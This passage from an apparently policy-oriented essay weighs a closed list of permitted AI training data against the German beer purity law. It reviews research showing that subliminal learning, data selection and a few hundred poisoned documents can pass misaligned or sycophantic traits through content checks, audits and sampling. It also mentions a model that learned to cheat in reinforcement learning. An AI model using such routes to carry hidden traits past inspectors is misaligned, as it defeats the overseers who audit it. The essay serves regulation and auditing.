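Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. They found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard instruction at the start of each conversation. Wolves appeared in 50.4% of one student model's answers when that instruction was the same in training and testing, but in only 12.9% when the testers left it out. The original model's rate was 8.9%. This dependence limits the effect, but it also means that a tester who omits or changes the instruction could miss the trait.

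Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirm part of this. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student model with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But they reject the conclusion that LoRA itself is the cause. Other common methods of limiting how far training changes a model also strengthened the effect, as did adding more distinct examples. Full training needed orders of magnitude more data than a small add-on to pass on the trait. Frontier developers often have that much data, so the low rate under full training is not very reassuring.

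Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student must share a starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many more combinations of small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* and found some transfer. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students became more likely to name the animal than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

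Sharing a starting model therefore makes the effect far stronger but isn't necessary. A shared starting model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, a common way to train a small model from a large one. Tang and colleagues used that method to transfer a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Most of these experiments involve favourite animals, but skills can pass the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a student on answers to unrelated requests from a teacher that counted the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. When the student shared the teacher's starting model, it became better at counting letters, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student built on a different model gained almost nothing (9.5%, against 9.3% for its control). Counting letters is very different from making a pathogen,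 but the result suggests that filtering a subject out of the student's training texts may not keep the student from learning it if the teacher has learned it.

### Why a check of the content fails

An inspector who reads the number lists will not find a coded message about cats. If the trait is carried by how often each number occurs, no single list will contain anything to object to. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only in how often each occurred, and in one family of models these still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In another family they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers can matter too.

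Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested a content check on responses from misaligned teacher models. They made the teachers misaligned by training them on bad medical or sports answers, had them respond to harmless requests, and used another model to remove any misaligned responses. After training on the remaining responses, a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers to test questions rose from 6.7% to 57.6%.

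The team then had the student write its own answers while the teacher only scored each word, and the rate of misaligned answers was 67.2%. In another version, the text consisted of correct reference solutions to mathematics problems, and the misaligned teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. Misaligned answers still rose to 21.8%, even though no check of the solutions could have found a fault.

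These teachers were far worse than any a responsible developer would choose, and they shared a starting model with their students. In the same experiments, training with a well-behaved teacher brought misaligned students almost back to normal. A list that controlled teachers could therefore help correct misaligned models as well as prevent harm.

Selecting data can have a similar effect even if no model writes any of it. *Logit-linear selection* starts with existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A model scores each pair with and without an instruction such as "flatter the user". The software keeps the pairs for which the instruction most increases the model's preference for the answer marked as preferred. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes choosing 25,000 pairs from 740,000 this way. Training on them made models more sycophantic,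 or more misaligned, than training on a random selection, including models other than the one that scored the pairs.

All 25,000 pairs came from the original dataset, so a list that permitted the dataset would also permit this selection. To prevent this, the list would have to cover the model that selected the pairs and the instruction it was given.

### The residue rule

German beer law already restricts one material according to its origin. Section 20 of the implementing regulation, as the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz publishes it, prohibits brewers from using residues in bottom-fermented beer if they came from brews made with sugar or other malts. The rule sets no minimum amount and doesn't require a test of the residues.

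The equivalent rule for AI would forbid developers to train on the output of any model that had learned from forbidden ingredients. Subliminal learning makes this rule easier to justify in AI than in brewing. A little leftover sugar is diluted in the next batch, but a model can produce unlimited output, and Feng and colleagues found that training on more of it strengthens the trait passed to the new model.

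The beer rule bans some residues but permits those from top-fermented beer made only with barley malt and without sugar. Similarly, the AI rule would allow synthetic data from a teacher model whose ingredients were all on the list. At first, though, hardly any teacher would qualify, because developers trained nearly all of today's capable models on unrestricted web text. Legislators would have to accept some existing teachers based on tests, or make developers wait until someone had built a good teacher from permitted data.

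The rule would also have to cover the teacher model's own teachers and earlier ancestors. Otherwise, a developer could use a forbidden model to train an intermediate one and present that one as the teacher. Compliance would be harder to check than in a brewery, because a model's ancestors may belong to several companies, some of which keep their training data secret.

### Three ways to define permitted synthetic data

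Suppose that a legislator is choosing between three definitions:

- **None.** Developers may not train on anything that an AI model wrote, translated or rewrote.
- **Listed teachers.** Developers may train on the output of models on an official list, if they record which model produced each item.
- **Content test.** Developers may train on the output of any model if each item passes an official test for harmful content.

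The table applies them to four batches of data that a developer might want to use.

| Batch | None | Listed teachers | Content test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that an unlisted model wrote from encyclopedia articles | Forbidden | Forbidden | Admitted |
| A listed model's attempts at software tasks | Forbidden | Admitted | Admitted |
| Number lists from a misaligned, unlisted model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Admitted |
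| Recent forum posts, some of them secretly written by chatbots | Chatbot posts forbidden, but hard to find | Chatbot posts forbidden, but hard to find | Admitted if harmless |
| Main cost | Loss of useful data | Examining teachers and keeping records | Hidden traits get through |

A complete ban on AI-generated text is the simplest rule to state, but it would require developers to give up the most. They would lose the records of software tasks that some now use in pretraining, and the rewritten web pages and refusals that made the models in *Safety Pretraining* safer. Taken literally, the ban would also end reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers. If legislators made an exception for those answers, a misaligned teacher could still score them, as in Askin and colleagues' experiment.

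The ban would also require developers to prove that people wrote the rest of their data. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, warn that AI text is contaminating the web and that methods for detecting it are not very effective. They fear "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on AI output lose rare information from the original data. In their example, 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has about an 82% chance of containing no red hats, and a model trained on such a sample may never mention one. If its output then enters the next model's training data, red hats become even rarer in that data.

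Text collected before 2022, when generative AI became widely available, is almost free of this problem. Burden and colleagues compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments need because it is less radioactive. But a list limited to such text would leave out more than four years of news and science, and people can easily change the date on a file. Burden and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how badly contamination will affect future models. Developers who choose and check their synthetic data have often had good results with it, so the danger of collapse is a better argument for labelling AI text than for banning all of it.

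The content test would be the easiest to apply, since a classifier could run it automatically. It would catch bomb recipes and open abuse but admit the number lists and filtered responses that made Askin and colleagues' student models misaligned. Better tests may help with ordinary prose, where people and models can sometimes spot faint traces of a teacher's preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also presents a method, SALVE, that recovered instructions reflecting the hidden trait from the selected answer pairs. This is promising, but SALVE searches for what a dataset teaches, and reading each item separately would not do the same.

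Only the list of teachers deals with where a trait comes from. Each entry would have to specify the model's exact version and the instructions it may receive, because the owl-loving teacher was an ordinary GPT-4.1 with one extra instruction. The EU similarly treats an additive as a new one if its production method changes significantly. Officials would also need to approve teachers quickly, or developers would be training their models with outdated ones.

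Legislators could also bar a teacher model from sharing a starting model with its student. This would block the strongest form of subliminal learning, but not the effects of data selection. It would also rule out some useful training. For instance, Anthropic had Claude rewrite ethical advice, and training on it later improved Claude's conduct.

### Component inventories

Any of these rules would need a record of what went into a model and where it came from. Software companies already keep something similar, called a software bill of materials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines it as a nested inventory of the elements that make up a piece of software. If a component turns out to have a flaw, a company can use the inventory to look up which of its products contain that component.

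The two main formats for exchanging these inventories are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both now have fields for models, datasets, licences and the origin of components. Because a format only determines how to record the information, governments have begun to suggest what developers should include. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries outlined the idea in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a more detailed list in May 2026.

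This list covers much of what a residue rule would need. It includes a model's lineage, including the models that the developer fine-tuned or learned from. For each dataset, it covers where the data came from, how it was processed, which software labelled and filtered it and, if the data is synthetic, how the developer produced it. It also includes a hash, which is a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can show that two companies used the same dataset, but it can't show that the dataset is harmless.

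However, the list has no separate entry for reward models or practice environments, although a developer could mention them under training methods. It also doesn't cover how much of each dataset the developer used. It includes the name of a teacher model but not the teacher's own data and components, so an official would have to find the teacher's inventory, if one exists. The G7 agencies also state that their "minimum elements" are not mandatory.

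Friedman and Leiserson (2026) make the opposite criticism of the list in *Driving AI Transparency*. They count 48 fields and argue that several, such as "security controls", are too vague for companies to fill in consistently. They would start with fewer fields that companies can complete now and add others later. That makes sense for tracking security flaws, where a partial inventory is still useful, but it is less suitable for a closed list, because a developer could leave out a component that breaks the rule.

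### Bans by origin

Some governments restrict AI by its maker instead. In February 2025 Australia ordered its government agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress that June, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI made by companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions. These are negative lists of suppliers, and they are easy to apply because a purchasing officer only needs to know who made the product.

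The maker's name reveals little about which other models were used to build a model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on the answers of its own R1 model, so they had American weights and a Chinese teacher. An American company could do the same and sell the result under its own name, or build its product directly on DeepSeek's published weights. A ban that named only DeepSeek's products might not cover either case.

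Research on subliminal learning suggests that officials should treat these two cases differently. A product built on DeepSeek's weights starts with everything in those weights, including any hidden fault. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers would learn whatever the answers openly express, but hidden traits would probably pass to it much more weakly because it started from a different model. A purchasing officer could tell the two apart from the lineage entry in the G7 list, if the seller had filled it in.

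## Could an inspector find out what went into a model?

The lineage entry in the G7 list is useful only if the seller fills it in truthfully, and a seller who has used forbidden data has a reason to lie. Inspectors who can examine only the finished model can sometimes show that its developer used a particular text, but not that the developer used nothing else. They can do much more if they have the training records, though they could still miss a few hundred forbidden documents.

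### Testing the finished model

Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it has seen. A membership test therefore measures how badly the model predicts each next token of a text (the "loss") and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the text was in the training data. But some texts are easy to predict anyway. A model may predict a standard software licence well whether or not it trained on that particular copy.

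Stronger tests correct for this with reference models. The tester trains many models similar to the target, about half of them with the text in question, and checks which half the target resembles. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 such models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They scored the test by how often it ranks a random training text above a random outside text, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

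Under normal training conditions the test never reached 0.7, scoring 0.699 on a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 on the largest. Repetition made detection easier. When the team trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. But a developer hiding forbidden text could use it only once. Hayes and colleagues also used 128 reference models, and no inspectorate is likely to train that many frontier models to check one.

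Testers can get a clearer signal by pooling evidence from a whole dataset. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three such methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

The best method compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model can't have been trained on. On a family of models with public training data, it was right in 28 of 32 trials. All four errors were failures to detect web-crawl text, the kind an inspector would most often be looking for. The method also raised false alarms when the comparison texts differed in kind from the suspect ones. Another method was right in half of the same trials, because it identified every text as training data, including those the developers had held back. Zarzecki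 and colleagues conclude that statistical detection can't yet replace transparent records.

Better statistics may not be enough to prove that a model was trained on a particular text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an accuser has to know how often the test gives a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the text. To find out, the accuser would have to retrain the model without the text, which is far too expensive and usually impossible for an outsider. Many testers instead compare the text with others written after the model's training ended, but newer texts differ in other ways, such as the dates and events they mention. An author's unpublished drafts aren't a fair comparison either, because other people quote the published version and the model may learn from the quotations.

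Under a closed list, a developer accused of using an unlisted text could also say that the model had learned the passage from an approved encyclopedia that quotes it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag texts that merely resemble a training text, and described how a company accused in court could use this to discredit the auditor. A test can also miss a text that was used in training. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased training text can keep sensitive information without matching the original.

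Researchers are still working on better tests. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a competition to detect which code files the model StarCoder2 was trained on. The organisers excluded near-duplicates of training files from the "unused" set. This makes the correct answers clear but leaves out the cases a developer would be most likely to dispute.

Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random markers to data before a model can train on it. A news site, for example, could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later compare the model's loss on that number with its loss on the alternatives. If the model never trained on the number, the chance that its loss is among the k lowest of N possible numbers is at most k/N. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the chance that the true one ranks in the lowest 1,000 by accident is at most one in a million.

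A regulator could ask websites that aren't on the list to add such numbers. A hit would be strong evidence that the text had reached the model, though perhaps through a copy on an approved site. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks and the word-for-word reproduction of long passages as evidence. Word-for-word reproduction needs careful interpretation, because models "may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on", according to the title of a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues cited in *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026).

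None of these methods can show that a developer kept to a closed list. Each needs a particular text or dataset to test, and the inspector will never have heard of most of the forbidden ones. Testing more texts also leads to more false accusations. With a false alarm rate of 1%, testing a million texts that the developer never used would produce about 10,000 of them.

### Looking inside the declared data

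Inspectors could start from the developer's records instead. Before training, a developer could compute a hash of each dataset, digitally sign the list of hashes and deposit it with the regulator. If it later swapped one dataset for another, the hashes would no longer match. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers could in theory already make verifiable statements about their data, but typically made general claims that nobody could verify.

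EU oversight still depends heavily on trusting developers. Those that follow the EU's code of practice describe how they filtered their data, but according to Kyrychenko and colleagues, officials check the description only after someone reports or detects an infringement.

Tax officials could compare a brewer's register with the sugar in his store, but an inspector with a list of hashes still has to check that the documents themselves are permitted. Suppose that a dataset contains a billion documents and that 250 of them are off the list, about the number that implanted a fault in the poisoning experiments. An inspector draws a random sample of a million. Each forbidden document has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that all 250 escape is 0.999 multiplied by itself 250 times. For N documents, k of them forbidden, and a sample of n:

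Probability of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k = 1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22%

At a minute per document, one person would need almost ten years of full-time work to check this sample, and would have a 78% chance of finding nothing forbidden. The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every forbidden document in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls from 22% to about 12%.

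Sampling works much better against large-scale cheating. If one document in every 1,000 is off the list, a sample of 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

To find rare forbidden documents, the inspector could run a classifier over the whole dataset and read only what it flags. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of forbidden documents and mistakenly flags 0.1% of permitted ones.

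| Method | Documents to read | Forbidden documents among them, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| Larger random sample | 12 million | 3 | 95% |
| Classifier, then reading what it flags | About 1 million | 225 | Nearly 100% |

Reading the flagged documents takes as long as reading the smaller sample, but they include 900 times as many forbidden ones. The computation is feasible, judging by EleutherAI's filter. However, the last figure in the table holds only if the classifier's errors are independent. If all 250 documents are variations on one text, the classifier may miss them all, and someone planting documents would try to make that happen.

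A closed list makes inspection simpler if officials have approved fixed copies of each source. A program could compare the hash of every document with a register of approved hashes, without judging what the document is about. But developers remove menus, duplicates and scanning errors, and these changes alter the hash, so the inspector would have to check the original files and then rerun the developer's cleaning software.

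### Proof of training data

A perfectly clean dataset proves little if the developer trained on a different one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a way to prove that the declared data produced the finished weights. Repeating every training run would cost a government as much computing as all the developers together, so they proposed a cheaper procedure:

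1. The developer computes a hash of every document and combines the hashes, together with a short random number, into a "seed". The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the documents. Changing one character in one document would change the entire order, so the developer can't train first and then look for an innocent dataset that would have led to the same model.
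2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
3. The developer gives the inspector the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
4. The inspector recomputes the seed and tests the model's memory. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, then gradually forgets. The inspector subtracts the loss on a document from the average loss on texts that the developer held back. This difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the document's turn. A sample of 1% of the documents is enough.
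5. The inspector measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, repeats the training for any stretch that looks odd and for some random ones, and compares the results with the reported checkpoints. They won't match exactly, because hardware adds a little noise.

Choi and colleagues tried this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The tests exposed a simulated developer who joined two training runs to hide the data used in one, and another who invented checkpoints to disguise the join. When the team added 5% undeclared code to one stretch of training, repeating that stretch revealed it. The memory and ordering tests would add about 1.3% to the cost of training, and repeating stretches would add more.

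The memory test can't find undeclared documents, because the inspector doesn't know which texts to try. Repeating a stretch of training can find them, but only if the inspector picks a stretch that contains them. If a developer spreads extra data over half of the stretches, five random checks will all miss it only about 3% of the time. If the extra data is in one of the 18 stretches in this experiment, a single random check has less than a 6% chance of finding it. A large addition would also move the weights suspiciously far, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount in a few stretches would escape detection. They say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted faults, so it would probably miss the 250 documents.

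The inspector also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run, and the developer has to trust the inspector with its most valuable secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposed similar checks for models trained on a public collection of data, predicted that developers would hesitate for that reason.

A more basic limit is that the method only works if the dataset exists before training starts, so it can't cover the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. An inspector could verify the pretraining of a model like Anthropic's reward seeker and still learn nothing about the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat.

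Later researchers have concentrated on secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement mathematically without revealing the information behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the hidden data. For example, an official might ask how many documents come from outside the list and receive a number the developer can't fake.

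Proof of how a model was trained would suit a closed list well, but the survey describes this as substantially harder than proving that a model produced a given answer, since training is long, partly random and vastly more complex. Some researchers therefore try to prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only the further training of an existing model, so the original model's ingredients would remain unproved. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's response to an authorised dataset without proving every training step. That might satisfy a hospital that wants a model trained on approved medical records, but a regulator would also need proof that the developer had used nothing else.

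### Counting the computation

Inspectors could also compare the declared training with the amount of computation the developer used. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that makes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If the data centre's records showed twice as many, the developer would have to explain the rest.

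Extra computation might have a good explanation, because developers also run experiments, restart failed runs and generate synthetic data. The comparison could still expose a hidden dataset of several trillion tokens. But 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would increase Apertus's total by less than two parts in 100 million. A developer who replaced permitted documents with forbidden ones of the same length would use no extra computation.

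### Auditors on site

Auditors working on site at the company can look beyond the official training records by examining download logs and storage systems, and by asking engineers about datasets that appear in one place but not another. Working on site could also make it easier to protect the company's secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, so that the full data and weights never leave it.

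Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but apparently not to check what went into their models. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes its main commitments, under which an independent auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". These controls concern the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

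The quoted commitments don't mention training data. An auditor might examine it if a company counted data filtering among its controls. The auditor would then check whether the filter worked as the company intended, with no outside list to compare it against.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired before the standards they are supposed to check exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The Accord is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, so an inspector of training data and components would need a separate legal mandate.

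### Lawsuits and whistleblowers

Outsiders have learned some of the most specific facts about training data through the courts. An American court can order a company to hand over evidence, a process called discovery. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on millions of its articles without permission. Lawyers for the newspaper and other publishers then searched OpenAI's training data on computers OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of their work.

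In another case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train its models. Evidence showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. No test of the finished model could have revealed that number, because the company kept many of the copies in a library and might never have trained on them.

Discovery is powerful but narrow, because plaintiffs in a copyright case look for their own works. They have no reason to look for text from an unapproved virology forum whose members don't object to its use. Discovery is also slow, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by the time a court reaches a decision.

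An engineer who collected the data already knows where it came from. In October 2024 Suchir Balaji, who had helped gather training data at OpenAI, said publicly that he believed the company's use of copyrighted material broke the law. A whistleblower can also make the technical checks much more effective by telling an inspector which dataset to open or which stretch of training to repeat. But perhaps only a few employees will know about a small violation, and a regulator can't rely on one of them coming forward.

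### What happens to the model?

In June 2025 the judge in *Bartz* ruled that training on the books was fair use under American copyright law, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to destroy any model.

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further in smaller cases. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face recognition models developed with its users' photos. In 2022 a settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had unlawfully collected from children. Both companies could continue operating without those models. The New York Times has asked for a similar order against a frontier model. A court might hesitate to grant it, because deleting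 the model would destroy a far larger investment and disrupt everyone who used it.

In 2024, Italy's data protection authority chose a milder penalty for OpenAI, fining it €15 million and ordering a six-month public information campaign. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, the authority found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis, along with other violations. OpenAI said it would appeal.

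Developers would usually prefer to keep the model and block the offending outputs. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that this doesn't remove the developers' liability. They argue that even if a repaired model behaved exactly like one that had never seen the forbidden data, the unlawful copying was complete as soon as it happened, just as a thief who returns the goods has still committed theft. They add that the weights may count as a copy if someone could recover the work from them, even when a filter stops ordinary users from seeing it.

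The paper's argument starts from the premise that training on copyrighted work without permission is infringement. The paper cites *Bartz* for its treatment of pirated books, but the same ruling went against the paper's position on training itself. The argument is stronger for a closed list, because an output filter can't undo the use of a forbidden ingredient.

The penalty would still have to reflect the offence and the chance of detection. If inspectors had only a 22% chance of catching a violation, a fine would have to exceed about four and a half times the gain to deter a developer that cared only about profit. Ordering the developer to delete the model might be a stronger threat, but the order wouldn't remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, or other models trained on its answers.

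## Would a closed list be fair to newcomers and to models trained abroad?

A regulator can inspect and fine domestic developers, but people in its country can also use models trained abroad under other rules. Germany had this problem with foreign beer. *Commission v. Germany and Article 36 Protection of Human Life and Health* (Lee, 1988) traces the dispute to a French exporter who complained to the European Commission in 1982 that German law kept his beer out because it contained additives. The Commission failed to persuade Germany to change the law and sued in 1984. The European Court of Justice ruled against Germany on 12 March 1987.

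### Two bans and two defences

German law restricted foreign beer in two ways. First, nobody could sell a drink as "Bier" unless it met the German ingredient rules, although an importer could sell a rice beer under another name. Second, the food law banned unauthorised additives, and the beer rules excluded even those the government had authorised for other drinks, so an importer couldn't sell a beer containing any of these additives under any name.

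Germany defended the naming rule as consumer protection. It argued that German drinkers took "Bier" to mean a drink made only from the listed ingredients, so a rice beer with that name would mislead them. It also argued that the rule didn't protect German brewers, because foreign brewers could follow the same recipe without buying German barley or hops.

The Court replied that consumers' expectations of a product differ between countries and change over time, and that the common market might help change them. Reserving the name for one recipe would prevent that. A national law must not "crystallize given consumer habits" to preserve the advantage of industries that already comply. The Court also found that "beer" was a generic term in the other member states, covering drinks made partly with rice or maize. Even the German statute used "Bier" for special beers that did not follow its recipe.

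Drinkers who cared about the ingredients could read a label. Germany objected that draught beer isn't sold in labelled bottles, but its own regulations already required information about certain beers on the cask or the tap. The Court added that compulsory labels must not present foreign beer as inferior.

Germany defended the additive ban on health grounds, arguing that some additives had unknown long-term effects and might build up in the body or interact with alcohol. Germans also drank a lot of beer, about 148 litres a year each by Lee's figures. But Germany's own tables showed that it allowed some of the same additives in all or virtually all other drinks. The Court held that general warnings about additives couldn't justify a stricter rule for beer.

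Finally, Germany argued that brewers who used only the listed materials didn't need additives. The Court answered that brewers who used other materials might need them. It held that judging the need for additives by the German recipe favoured German production methods and was a disguised restriction on trade.

Lee agrees with the Court's decision but finds its reasoning inconsistent. The Court told governments to consider national eating habits when they assess a health risk, yet it forbade laws that fix consumer habits in place. Lee suggests that a government could satisfy both demands by revising its limits as habits change, as the Court had required for pesticides.

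The argument from consumer expectations would be even weaker for AI, since hardly anyone thinks the word "chatbot" guarantees a particular set of training texts. Safety is a better defence, but the regulator would have to be consistent. If a list excluded a virology journal from training but the same model was allowed to read it through a search tool, the regulator would need a reason for the difference. Being able to monitor searches wouldn't be a sufficient reason for open-weight models.

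### Permission in advance

The European Court of Justice accepted closed lists in principle. Where the science is uncertain and there are no common European rules, each country may decide how much health protection it wants. It may also forbid additives until it has authorised them, which the Court said met "a genuine need of health policy".

The Court attached conditions to this power. Traders must have an easily accessible procedure for getting an additive authorised within a reasonable time, and they must be able to challenge an unjustified refusal in court. The authorities may ask a trader for the information it has, but they must show that the prohibition is justified. If another member state allows the additive, the authorities must authorise it in imports when it poses no health risk and meets a real need. The German beer rules had no procedure for getting an additive onto the list.

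A closed list for AI could meet these conditions if it had a procedure like the EU's for additives, but faster. The authority would have to justify each refusal, which would be harder for a single website than for an additive, so it would lose many cases unless the law let it assess whole collections.

The judgment would not directly help an American or Chinese developer, because it concerned trade between member states. It also dealt with national rules in an area that had no common European rules. If the EU adopted a single list for AI, French and German developers would face the same requirements.

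### Free imports and bound brewers

The ingredient rule for German breweries survived because it did not apply to imports. Germany changed only its treatment of foreign beer, which may now be called "Bier" if it counts as beer where it was made. Under the *Bierverordnung*, if foreign beer contains an additive that needs authorisation, that additive must also have an exception under German food law.

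A French brewer may therefore sell rice beer in Munich, though a Munich brewer is not allowed to make it. The Neuzelle brewery complained about the same unequal treatment.

After the judgment, German brewers said they would keep to the purity standards and use the Reinheitsgebot as a quality mark, rather than demand the same freedom for themselves. According to Lee, two big supermarket chains, Coop and Tengelmann, also planned to boycott imports that didn't comply. Foreign beer had only 3.3% of the market in 1980, though French and Dutch brewers promised large advertising campaigns. The German brewers gave up little by keeping to the old rule, because many of their customers preferred beer made under it.

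AI developers could not count on such loyalty. If a closed list made domestic models weaker or more expensive, most customers would presumably choose foreign ones. Developers can also move training abroad by renting computers in another country, which is easier than moving a brewery. A list that bound only domestic developers might drive training abroad without changing which models people use.

### Did the list narrow German brewing or protect it?

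Beervana reports that German beer styles have become rigid, that consumption per person has long been falling slowly, and that some local styles, such as altbier, are in danger. It doesn't blame the Reinheitsgebot alone. Jan Matysiak, a German brewer working in Texas, points out that the permitted ingredients are enough to make an India pale ale. The article concludes that brewers and drinkers have restricted themselves far more than the law has.

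That is probably right about hoppy and barrel-aged beers, but not about beers that depend on herbs or fruit. The national law of 1906 excluded many of those northern styles, and a brewer can't replace coriander with another variety of barley. The list therefore reduced variety directly in some cases, and in others by leading customers to believe that only a few styles were proper beer.

Small brewers survived under the Reinheitsgebot's short list of ingredients, perhaps because any of them could buy barley and hops. Lee reports that almost half of the world's 3,000 breweries were in West Germany in the 1980s, many of them selling mainly in their own area. The law may have helped them by keeping out large foreign competitors, or Germans may just have liked local beer.

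The claim that the law protects quality is harder to assess. The law stops brewers from replacing malt with cheap sugar or rice, which is useful if drinkers prefer the taste of malt. But it can't make a careless brewer competent, and Belgian brewers make much-admired beers with sugar and spices. The list can even make good brewing harder, for example by ruling out pure acid.

A closed list for AI might likewise leave many developers with similar products. If they all trained on the same approved collections, their models would tend to have the same gaps, such as weak knowledge of hobbies or smaller languages. They could also share a hidden fault, because a few hundred malicious documents in one approved source would reach every developer who used it. If developers chose their own sources, they might not all be affected.

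### Foreign training under the AI Act

The EU treats foreign AI models differently from how Germany had to treat foreign beer. Copyright law is territorial, so a company that trains a model in California does not have to follow EU copyright law there. But if it offers the model in the EU, the AI Act requires it to have a policy for complying with EU copyright rules, including owners' opt-outs, wherever the training took place. Hacker explains that a company without an effective policy would violate the AI Act even though it hadn't infringed EU copyright.

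The rule puts domestic and foreign developers on a more equal footing and makes moving abroad less attractive. Hacker nonetheless calls it "highly controversial and problematic", because it extends EU copyright standards to the rest of the world. If Britain, the United States, India and China did the same, developers would face many partly conflicting rules.

Closed lists would make the conflict worse, because a developer who wanted to sell one model everywhere could use only data that was on every country's list. If five countries each independently approved 80% of the available text, only about 33% (0.8⁵) would be on all five lists. Real lists would overlap more, but political differences could make some conflicts impossible to resolve, for example if one country required a source that another forbade.

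Large companies could train separate models for different markets, while a newcomer would probably have to choose one. Countries could reduce the problem by recognising each other's approvals, as Germany now accepts beer that is legal in its country of origin. But then the least demanding country would in effect set the standard for all of them.

### Getty Images and the imported model

British courts have considered whether existing copyright law applies to a model trained abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on its photographs without permission. Stability is based in London, but by the end of the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence that the model was trained in the UK and dropped that part of its claim.

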